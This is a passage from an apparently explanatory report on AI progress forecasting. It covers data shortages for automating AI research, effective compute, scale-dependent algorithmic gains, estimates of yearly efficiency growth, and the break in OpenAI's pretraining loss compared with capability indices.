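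Grading research is also slow and expensive. By Mechanize's figures, generating 64 attempts at a task costs about $480. If the task is a coding problem, running the tests adds little to that cost. Suppose instead that each attempt proposes an experiment that can be graded only by running it, which takes 1,000 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, grading all 64 proposals costs $128,000, more than 250 times as much as generating them, and the results may take weeks. Even then the grades are unreliable, since a sensible idea can fail and a poor one can succeed by chance.

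Some research fits into cheap tasks. Barber and Denain mention one in which a model has to train a small language model as fast as possible and is scored on the time taken. This teaches the model to tune a training run, a much narrower skill than deciding what a laboratory should study next year. Developers can also study their own research as it happens and have AI write demonstrations and grading guides for the parts their models do badly.

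AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, according to Transformer, and tens of billions on compute. They could afford much more data, but there may not be enough experts to make it. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds environments for several leading developers. He told Transformer that very few people have the expertise the company needs for its work on one kind of security attack. He warned that if developers expand too quickly, "you'll just produce slop".

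How much of this data developers need depends on how well skills learned on tasks that are cheap to train on carry over to research. Forethought thinks this transfer has been limited so far. More encouragingly, METR found that models' designs for new evaluations went from clearly inadequate to borderline in a year, but this doesn't show whether the models improved through practice on other tasks or because developers had bought data for this one.

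### Better data or better algorithms

Researchers usually use "algorithmic progress" to mean any reduction in the compute needed for a given result. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued that much of this progress comes from better data. Qwen3 has almost the same architecture as the older Llama 2 but performs much better, which Millidge attributed to training text chosen to teach the skills that benchmarks test. Millidge relied on experience rather than measurements, and suggested that training old and new kinds of model on old and new data, with the same compute, could settle the question.

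*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment that compared the effects of better data and better model designs. The researchers combined public model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025, trained each combination using up to 10^19 operations, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for the same score 12-fold, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold.

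The researchers describe these gains as mostly independent. If they were, replacing both the model and the data would have reduced the compute 44-fold. The measured improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Either the gains overlap a good deal or the measurements are noisy, so the split between data and models is only rough.

The experiment also used only a ten-millionth of the compute of a 10^26-FLOP run. Small models benefit more from careful filtering because they have less capacity to spare for useless data. Much of the work on model design has gone into preventing large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that does not appear in small runs.

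MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* supports a different explanation, that most of the compute savings over the past decade came from a few changes of method that help more in larger training runs. But its experiments didn't test improvements in data, so they can't rule out a large contribution from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers both explanations and finds that neither fully fits the evidence. Models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that depend on scale. But some studies that try to exclude synthetic data and distilled models still find very fast progress.

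The answer affects how long the trend can last. Most of the datasets in the experiment on Patel's website are different selections from the same archive of web pages, and developers can improve a selection only so far. According to the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that much of this work is training models on different data and comparing the results. Automated researchers could do that, so they might speed up progress in data as well.

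### How timeline models treat data

The AI Futures Model, which Eli Lifland co-authored and uses with colleagues for their forecasts, has no separate variable for data and implicitly treats it as improving in proportion to algorithms. Lifland thought that modelling data properly would probably make the forecast slightly later. In 2025, Lifland's median date from the model for an AI that could replace a leading developer's coding staff was late 2030. Lifland's own forecast was mid-2032, partly because of possible data shortages and partly to allow for mistakes in the model. Both dates now look late compared with the November 2026 forecast that AI would probably take over all of a developer's research during 2027.

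Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* defines software to include data, algorithms and every other source of progress except additional compute. In its model, research labour and experiment compute produce all software progress, so more AI researchers automatically lead to better data, whether or not anyone has a source for that data.

A simple calculation shows roughly how much this assumption matters. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and software improves threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold. It would then take 2.8 years to reach a threshold a thousand times above the present level. Suppose also that data accounts for two-thirds of the software improvement on a logarithmic scale, about the share in the experiment on Patel's website. If data stopped improving and algorithms continued as before, effective compute would grow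 5.8-fold a year and reaching the threshold would take 3.9 years. That delay of a little over a year would be serious for a forecast of 2027 but minor for one of 2045.

### Whether data could stop rapid self-improvement

In a software intelligence explosion, AI would improve AI software faster and faster with little growth in the supply of chips. Forethought argues that data shortages would slow this process but wouldn't stop it from accelerating.

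Part of the argument is that better software reaches the same ability with less compute and less data, so progress doesn't require ever larger datasets. Another part is that researchers can reuse the same text across experiments, which is correct, since comparing fifty training methods takes no more text than comparing two. The claim about needing less data has weaker support. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that better image-recognition algorithms had mostly saved compute rather than data. Language models may differ, but Forethought itself says it is unclear how much their data efficiency has improved.

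Developers now improve the quality of their data by paying experts and by building tasks from software that people have written. Once an AI has overtaken the experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist. Forethought accepts that this is harder, but expects it to lengthen every stage of progress by about the same proportion. For example, if each stage took 50% longer, stages of 12, 9 and 6.75 months would become 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, and progress would still accelerate.

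That conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If it grew by 40% at each stage, every stage would take 5% longer than the one before. Forethought's main reason for optimism is that setting a hard problem and checking the answer is usually easier than solving it. This is convincing for mathematics and code, but much less so for choosing research directions, where checking takes the most resources.

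AI systems would also have little training data about newly invented methods. Today's models learned about current techniques from millions of posts, tutorials and programs, but a technique that an AI invented last week might have a single write-up. The AI could use some compute to generate a large and varied set of examples for its successors. Overall, Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

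Reed expects a delay of several years. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, collecting enough recordings to begin training would take months, and the first attempt would fail. Neither side can point to a case of fully automated AI research, so they disagree mostly about how much an AI would learn from a few examples.

Forethought's argument also begins at the point where AI can already do as much research as a developer's human staff, so it is little reassurance to someone forecasting when AI will get there. Forethought says data shortages could significantly delay the automation of AI research, depending on how well reinforcement learning carries over to new tasks as developers scale it up.

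## Effective compute

Better data and better algorithms both let a developer reach the same result with fewer operations. Forecasters combine this saving with growth in training compute by using effective compute, which is the compute that an older method, the reference method, would have needed to match a model. The definition is

E = C × S,

where C is the training compute the developer actually used. S, the algorithmic efficiency, is the compute the reference method would need for the same performance, divided by C. If a model took 10^25 FLOP and the reference method would need 4 × 10^25 to match it, S is 4 and the effective compute is 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

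C cancels out of the product, so E depends only on how well the model performs and on the reference method's scaling curve. Nobody trains a leading model with the reference method, since that would take more compute than the real run. Researchers estimate how much compute it would take by fitting a curve to smaller runs and extending it. Two researchers who agree on every fact about a model can still disagree about its effective compute because they chose different reference methods or tests.

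The idea goes back to Hernandez and Brown, who in 2020 measured how much training compute an image-recognition system needed to match AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) reports Hernandez and Brown's result as a 44-fold reduction between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) applied the approach to text. Using more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023, it estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction a year. The 90% range for the halving time was 2 to 22 months.

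Hernandez and Brown measured the factor by which the compute needed to repeat an old result had fallen. Forecasters use that factor to work out how far a new model is ahead of older ones. The two calculations give the same number only if S is the same for small and large training runs.

### Why the saving depends on the size of the run

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought gives a simple hypothetical example in which S changes with size. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 operations. In 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10^25 operations and improved methods. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the efficiency gain is 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3.

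If the company used the 2026 methods at the old size of 10^25 operations, the resulting model would be weaker than the one it released in 2026. The 2025 methods could match it with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, so the gain at this size is 2.5 instead of 3.3. Both gains are correct, but they apply to different amounts of training compute. Effective compute grew tenfold between the two released models, but if the company's training compute had stayed at its 2025 level, the new methods would have raised effective compute only 2.5-fold. A forecaster who uses the 3.3 figure but assumes that compute stops growing will predict too much progress.

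Scaling laws show where the difference comes from. Leave aside the part of the loss that no training can remove, and suppose the rest follows

old loss = a × C^(−b1)

new loss = a' × C^(−b2).

The constants a and a' set how high each curve lies. The exponents b1 and b2 set how fast loss falls as compute grows. To find S, take a run of size C with the new method and ask how much compute, C_old, gives the old method the same loss:

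a × C_old^(−b1) = a' × C^(−b2).

Solving for C_old and dividing by C gives

S = (a/a')^(1/b1) × C^(b2/b1 − 1).

The first factor is constant. The second changes with the size of the run unless b1 and b2 are equal, in which case its exponent is zero and the factor equals 1. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the two methods are straight lines, and the horizontal distance between them represents S. That distance is constant only if the lines are parallel, which happens when b1 and b2 are equal.

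A small difference in slope compounds over the range of compute that matters to forecasters. If b2 is 10% larger than b1, S grows 1.26-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, and 3.2-fold between 10^20 and 10^25 operations. Davidson's two gains fit the formula if the new exponent is about 26% larger than the old one. The lines can also cross, in which case the method that performs better in large runs performs worse in small ones, and a developer who tests only small models might discard it.

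### Experiments on old and new methods

The rate of progress that the 2024 paper inferred from published results implied a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In the MIT FutureTech study, Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions could have produced that gain.

Researchers started with a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced one modern component at a time with an older equivalent. The components included how the network tracks word order, how it keeps its internal numbers in a stable range, and the optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting parameters during training. Most of the modern components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from the Transformer itself, predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, the leading design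 for text before Transformers, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

Next, Gundlach and colleagues trained each kind of network at many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and fitted the exponents. These were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a Transformer with mostly older components and 0.093 for a modern one. The two Transformer lines are therefore almost parallel, and the LSTM's is much flatter. With these values in the formula for S, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. Part of that growth was visible in the experiments, where the advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one.

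The other large scale-dependent improvement was the change to Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of roughly 20 tokens per parameter. A 2020 rule had led developers to make models too large and train them on too little text. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from a formula instead of running an experiment, and got about 1.2-fold at 10^20 operations and 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22, the amount they assumed was typical for a notable model in 2023.

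At that size, they attribute a 352-fold gain to the Transformer, 3.7-fold to the better balance of text and parameters, and 2.6-fold to everything else they counted. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold. The first two depend on scale and account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10^16 operations, the same inventions together might give only a 20-fold gain.

The qualitative result is better supported than the totals. The researchers measured the difference in slopes directly, but only in tiny runs, and the 2023 figures extend those slopes by about five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals as low as 485-fold or as high as almost 36,000-fold. A version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for the machine learning conference ICML gave 6,930-fold, twice the current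 figure. Researchers have also put far more effort into learning how to scale Transformers than LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might fall behind more slowly.

By contrast, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) tested whether scaling exponents had changed over time and found a negligible effect. But its data came from published models, and later models usually had both better methods and more compute. Such data can't easily distinguish a steady stream of new inventions from a few old ones that help more in larger runs. A controlled experiment can, so the small experiments deserve more weight on whether slopes differ, although they provide little evidence about the size of the effect in a run of 10^26 operations.

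Some of the "everything else" may depend on scale too. Gundlach and colleagues counted a constant twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points to two studies that found larger gains, 7-fold at 10^22 operations in one and 20-fold at 10^20 in the other. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute. The article also mentions a finding that filtering training data helps small runs but can hurt large ones.

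The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition running since 2024, tracks progress in training efficiency at a small, fixed scale. Entrants try to train a language model to a set loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The main track allows about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Between GPT-2 and the records of 2026, efficiency at this scale improved about 1.6-fold a year, or roughly 30-fold in total. Only about 10% of the time saved since 2024 came from running the same operations faster, and the rest came from doing fewer operations.

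That rate is well below the 2.8-fold a year in the 2024 paper, which is expected if large runs benefit more from new methods. But the competition also holds the data constant, which removes another source of progress. Adding rough allowances for better text and better use of it raises the rate to about 2.2-fold a year. Gains in a second track, for models with about 350 million parameters, are similar to those in the first, which fits the finding that the benefit of most individual changes depends little on scale. Some winning tricks probably work only at the scale used in the competition.

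When the benefit of an improvement depends on scale, measured algorithmic efficiency depends heavily on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with 4.1 times as much compute each year and no further inventions. The algorithmic efficiency of these models grows about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but the same models stay at a constant efficiency of two when measured against an ordinary Transformer, assuming the mixture-of-experts gain is constant.

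*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual estimate of algorithmic progress to economists' estimate of productivity growth, which is the growth left over after accounting for measured inputs. It concludes that simply multiplying algorithms by compute is the wrong model. It also describes an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only if the developer has enough training compute to exploit them. Under that model, automated researchers could develop much better methods and see little benefit until larger training runs became possible. The experiments don't support this extreme model, because many of the smaller improvements worked equally well at every size tested.

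### Measuring progress every few months

Davidson accepts that scale dependence inflates estimates of progress at constant compute, but thinks the effect is small in practice. The size of the error depends on the time between comparisons, and he guesses that AI companies measure their efficiency gains every few months. Comparing a 2026 model with an LSTM counts a decade of growth in the Transformer's advantage as new progress, but last quarter's methods also use Transformers, so comparing the model with them avoids this error.

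In his example, the yearly comparison gives a gain of 3.3, about a third more than the 2.5 measured at constant compute. The error is smaller with quarterly comparisons if the methods and the scaling exponent improve steadily through the year. Training runs grow only about 1.3-fold per quarter, and each comparison includes only a quarter of the year's change in the exponent, so each quarterly gain is less than 2% too high. The product of the four gains is about 7% too high.

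Frequent comparisons remove only the part of a gain that comes from enlarging runs after a developer has adopted a method, but larger runs may also help developers find new methods. Forethought argues that a scale-dependent improvement is easier to notice in a large experiment, where it beats a carefully tuned older method by a wider margin. If training compute stopped growing, discoveries could slow even if every quarterly measurement had been accurate. Forethought also accepts that the opposite could happen, since today's scale might have made possible many good methods that nobody has found yet.

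To test Davidson's claim, a company would need to publish the performance of its new methods at both the old and the new run size, along with the scaling curve of its old methods. The error is the difference between the new methods' gains over the old ones at the two sizes. Repeating this every few months would also show whether new methods still arrive at the same rate when training compute grows more slowly. Only the companies have these results, and Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) argues for making them public.

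### Estimates of the yearly gain

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, produced the best-known recent estimate, a sixfold gain each year. They first scored each model by the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

score = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the benefit from more compute and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because each generation includes several sizes trained in the same way. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

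The result is very sensitive to k, which appears inside an exponential. Lowering k by a quarter would raise a sixfold gain to almost 11-fold. A low k means that extra compute explains little of the improvement, so the calculation attributes more of it to better methods. The first Llama generation alone gives a fivefold gain, Llama 2 gives fourfold and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. The result also depends on the choice of models. When Ho, Denain and colleagues followed the models with the best methods for their date, instead of the most capable ones, the estimate rose to ninefold. They also had to assume that S does not depend on scale, because they had too little data to check.

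The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the training compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. It fits a separate trend at each level. The weighted average of these trends is a 60-fold reduction per year, and the median is 16-fold. The author expected a reduction of about 20-fold in the following year.

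| Estimate | What it compares | Period | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet on images | 2012–2019 | 1.7 | – |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Compute for a given performance at predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss against an LSTM, with growing runs | 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.6 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Loss of a small model on fixed data | 2019–2026 | 1.6 | – |
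| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Score across many benchmarks | To 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Compute to reach an existing benchmark level | To 2025 | 16 or 60 | – |
| Epoch AI | Overall judgement, including reinforcement learning | Early 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The ranges in the table aren't comparable. The range for Gundlach and colleagues reflects only the 25% change in the exponent gap, and the true uncertainty is larger.

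Much of the spread comes from what each researcher measured. The lowest figures come from loss or from a single old test, and the highest from recent benchmarks. Developers have worked increasingly on reinforcement learning and specially chosen data, which can raise benchmark scores far more than they reduce loss. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses at 4.5-fold a year for overall ability and somewhat less than threefold for loss alone. A forum reply called *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* reports a more than tenfold gain on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage, without distillation or synthetic data. Part of such a gain on a single benchmark could come from training text that happens to resemble the test.

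Estimates also depend on the period they cover, since reasoning models arrived only in late 2024. A catch-up estimate may also be high because a developer that follows others can learn from their published methods or train on their models' outputs. A trend fitted to a few models can be absurd. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold monthly gain continued for a year, the total gain would be 5^12, or 244 million-fold.

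Larger datasets don't remove every problem. The 2024 paper assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, although some were clearly ahead. Parker Whitfill, who has made his own estimates, argued that this could bias the result substantially in either direction. Epoch AI accepts that the true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

Agreement between estimates can be misleading as well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists estimates that imply halving times of 8 months (the 2024 estimate from published results), 6 months (a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei) and 7½ months (an estimate from falling prices). These are different quantities, so their closeness is weak evidence that any of them is right.

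A range of 3- to 10-fold seems a more reasonable estimate of present progress in overall ability than any single figure, though even this may be out of date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's code had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. That change reflects both larger runs and better methods, so it can't simply be added to the table.

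The spread has a modest effect on dates. With training compute growing fourfold a year, a thousandfold rise in effective compute takes 3.7 years if efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year, 2.2 years if it improves 6-fold and 1.6 years if it improves 20-fold. This assumes a fixed threshold. A forecaster who derived the threshold from one estimate of S and the growth rate from another would be mixing units.

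### Abilities the reference method might never reach

The definition of S assumes that the reference method could match the new model with enough compute, which may not be true. Suppose an old method's loss can approach 2.0 but never reach it, and each hundredfold increase in compute halves the remaining distance. Going from 2.1 to 2.05 takes a hundred times the compute, and going from 2.1 to 2.025 takes ten thousand times. No amount of compute would let the old method match a new one that reaches 1.99. S therefore grows without limit as the new model's loss falls toward 2.0, and is undefined at 2.0 and below. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this case in their formal definition.

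Their own fits don't show such a barrier. The loss that no amount of training would remove was close to 1.9 for the LSTM and both Transformers. But they trained all the networks on passages of only 128 tokens, about a long paragraph. A network that could never learn to keep track of a whole book might still seem able to catch up in that test.

The supply of text sets another limit. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^30 operations needs about 1,800 trillion tokens, six times Villalobos and colleagues' central estimate of the usable stock. If a model trained with the new method has an effective compute of 10^30, its own run may be quite feasible, but nobody could properly carry out the equivalent run with the reference method, even with enough chips. The number still ranks the two models correctly, but it is a larger amount of compute only in a figurative sense.

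For models trained with reinforcement learning, estimates of effective compute depend heavily on how performance is measured. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. If performance is measured by loss, the extra training that turned GPT-4o into the reasoning model o1 added nothing to effective compute, and S fell slightly because C rose. On benchmarks, the gain is large. Ho, Denain and colleagues give GPT-4o a score of 1.77 and o1, at its high setting, 2.28. With their average value of k, that difference equals about 21 times the training compute, compared with 13 times using the value from Llama 2 and 70 times using the value from Llama 3.1. Epoch AI separately estimates a roughly tenfold gain for early reasoning models, based on science and mathematics questions. All these benchmark estimates also include the benefit of using more compute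 when answering.

The equation relating score to compute has no ceiling, so it converts any score into a compute figure. For o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model, that figure is about 82 times GPT-4o's training compute. It would be the same even if no amount of ordinary pretraining could produce a model that works through long problems as o3 does. GPT-4.5, which relied mainly on more pretraining, scored 2.09, so pretraining does raise the score. It is unknown whether more pretraining would ever have raised it to o3's 2.51.

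The gain from reinforcement learning probably depends on scale as well, because a model too weak to succeed at any of its attempts has nothing to learn from. Forethought notes that small models also seem to stop improving much earlier than large ones. The same technique could therefore do very little for GPT-2 but greatly improve a model a million times larger. Forethought knows of no published measurement of how the gain changes with compute. Measuring it would be hard because the most valuable effect may be on tasks unlike those in training, for which there is no agreed test.

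Distillation creates the opposite problem, because a student model that takes little compute to train has a very large S. Yet Epoch AI explains that if the largest teacher so far took 10^25 operations to train, distillation doesn't let a developer use another 10^25 to get a better model than the teacher. A forecaster who includes such savings in the growth of effective compute will count copies that took less compute to train as progress at the frontier.

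### Where effective compute works well

Effective compute is most reliable for comparing similar methods at similar sizes. A developer choosing between two training methods can run both at several scales, measure the loss on the same text and extend the curves a short distance. The developer has actually carried out the reference runs, and the extrapolation is too short for any difference in slope to change the comparison much.

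Effective compute is also useful for tracking how much the training compute needed for an existing ability falls over time. Epoch AI gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model from 2025. It used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scored much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Comparing the two along the trend for earlier GPT models gives an improvement of 2- to 5-fold a year. A regulator can use this rate to judge how soon a fixed compute threshold will need revision, without assuming anything about abilities that no model has yet.

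If training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, counting gains from scale and gains from invention together in S causes little error in a forecast of the next year or two. The past growth of S already includes the extra benefit that old methods gain from larger runs. If compute growth slows, a forecast that lowers the growth of C but not of S will understate the slowdown. In Gundlach and colleagues' example, efficiency measured against an LSTM rises 63% a year without any new invention while compute grows 4.1-fold. If compute only doubled each year, the same relation would give about 27%.

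## Pretraining loss and capability indices

Any estimate of effective compute depends on how the forecaster measures performance, usually by pretraining loss or an index built from benchmark scores. Both measure the results of developers' compute, data and research, so forecasters can use them to check whether effective compute tracks ability. For OpenAI's models, the two measures have given conflicting results for most of the period since 2023.

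### Log-perplexity

Developers often report pretraining loss as log-perplexity. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, this is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. For example, if the model gave the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average is 1.15. Perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 3.2 equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of zero.

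Small differences in log-perplexity add up over a long text. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. These values correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. Over 100 tokens, the later model therefore gives the correct text about three million times the probability that GPT-4 does.

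In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues for tracking pretraining loss. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a program can store likely tokens in fewer bits. Pachocki argues that the core of modern AI is training ever better compressors on very large amounts of data, and that other techniques mostly use the intelligence that pretraining has already produced.

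The test text has to be new to the model, or a low loss might only reflect memorisation. OpenAI uses unpublished code from its monorepo, the single repository in which a company keeps its code. Staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* joked that "a model is its monorepo loss" and called this their best test of its kind.

Even on identical text, losses from different developers aren't directly comparable. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, points to differences in tokenizers and vocabulary size. Suppose two models assign a file the same probability, with a negative logarithm of 900. If one model splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 1.00. These models predict the file equally well, yet the gap between them is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

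Training data also makes loss hard to compare between models, because a model trained on more code will predict code better, whether or not it is better at anything else. For this reason, Patel and Han compared the models in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) on benchmarks instead of loss, and accepted noisier results.

### How a capability index works

A capability index infers a hidden quantity, ability, from scores on many tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the method for a mathematics index that Epoch AI built to sit on the same scale as its main index, the ECI. The assumption is that

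chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. The ECI applies the same kind of curve to whole benchmarks.

If two benchmarks have a slope (a) of 1 and difficulties of 0 and 3, a model with an ability of 1 scores 73% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. A model with an ability of 4 scores 98% and 73%. Epoch AI has only the scores, so it searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still be placed on one scale if enough other models took both benchmarks. The easy benchmark barely distinguishes between high-ability models. If ability rises from 4 to 6, the score on it rises from 98% to just under 100%, while the score on the hard one rises from 73% to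 95%.

The index's units are a convention because the benchmark scores can't determine them. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. So does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by choosing index values for two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and one index point is a twentieth of the distance between them.

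The spacing between the points also depends on the assumed S-shaped curve. A curve of another shape might fit the same scores about as well but stretch parts of the scale, so that progress that was linear on one scale would be curved on the other. Whether the index appears to have sped up therefore depends partly on the choice of curve.

With that caveat, Epoch AI found in April 2026 that progress on the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index had accelerated when reasoning models arrived. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several curves fitted each series well, so the exact rate is uncertain. The fourth measure, based on the benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so skills that developers train through reinforcement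 learning may help less there. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect.

An industry-wide trend can also hide differences between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, argues that the acceleration of 2024 was specific to OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling of pace only in late 2025. If Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reasoning training later, that would explain the second acceleration without a new cause, such as AI helping with the research.

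### The break in OpenAI's losses

Pachocki published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain, who analysed them for METR with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range for this ratio as four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

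Standard scaling laws would have predicted a gradual slowdown, because steady growth in effective compute reduces the loss by a little less each year. To speed up, a developer must increase its effective compute faster than before or find methods with a better scaling curve.

The new rate looks high partly because the old one was so low. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the fall in loss before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with GPT-4.5 as a temporary exception. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

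The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks this stall explains most of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its problems with large runs, it could apply its accumulated methods together and use computing capacity it previously couldn't. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but considers it the leading explanation until someone offers a better one.

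A rough calculation supports gw. The staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* treated each whole version number as a hundredfold step, which makes GPT-4.5 about a tenfold step from GPT-4. Loss fell by about 0.034 over that step, from 0.91 to 0.876. Suppose that since GPT-4, OpenAI's training compute had grown fourfold a year and its methods had improved 2.8-fold a year, the 2024 estimate for predicting text. Effective compute would have grown about 11-fold a year, and loss would have fallen by about 0.036 a year. From GPT-4's 0.91 in March 2023, loss would have reached about 0.78 by November 2026, close to the 0.76 that Pachocki mentions. OpenAI could therefore have achieved most of the reduction since February by returning to its earlier trend. However, the calculation relies on only two models, which may have used different tokenizers.

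In December, Kaplan responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve from Claude 1 to its latest internal models, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Each company tests on its own text, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggested this was partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's stayed fairly flat. A company with no backlog should show a smaller break, as Anthropic did, but OpenAI's backlog can't explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster.

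The explanation affects forecasts because a company can use up a backlog only once. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the rate since February, about 20 months at the steady rate calculated above, and 2.7 years at the rate before 2026. The next two or three OpenAI models should therefore help distinguish a lasting acceleration from a period of catching up.

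Other critics doubt the measurements. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI hadn't corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and usually cuts text into fewer tokens, which would raise the loss per token and could make the flat years look flatter than they were. A tokenizer change could explain the break in February 2026 only if OpenAI changed tokenizers again at about that time.

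OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz considers possible but unlikely. Since every model predicts the same text, a few unusually hard files would raise all the losses and largely cancel out of the comparison. A small set is a bigger problem if it over-represents a kind of text that is more common in newer models' training data. Ord raised this possibility too, since recent models have trained more heavily on code.

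### Similar losses, different scores

Anthropic scores models on the AECI, its own version of the capability index. Kaplan compared those scores with the losses OpenAI had published, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the results.

| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
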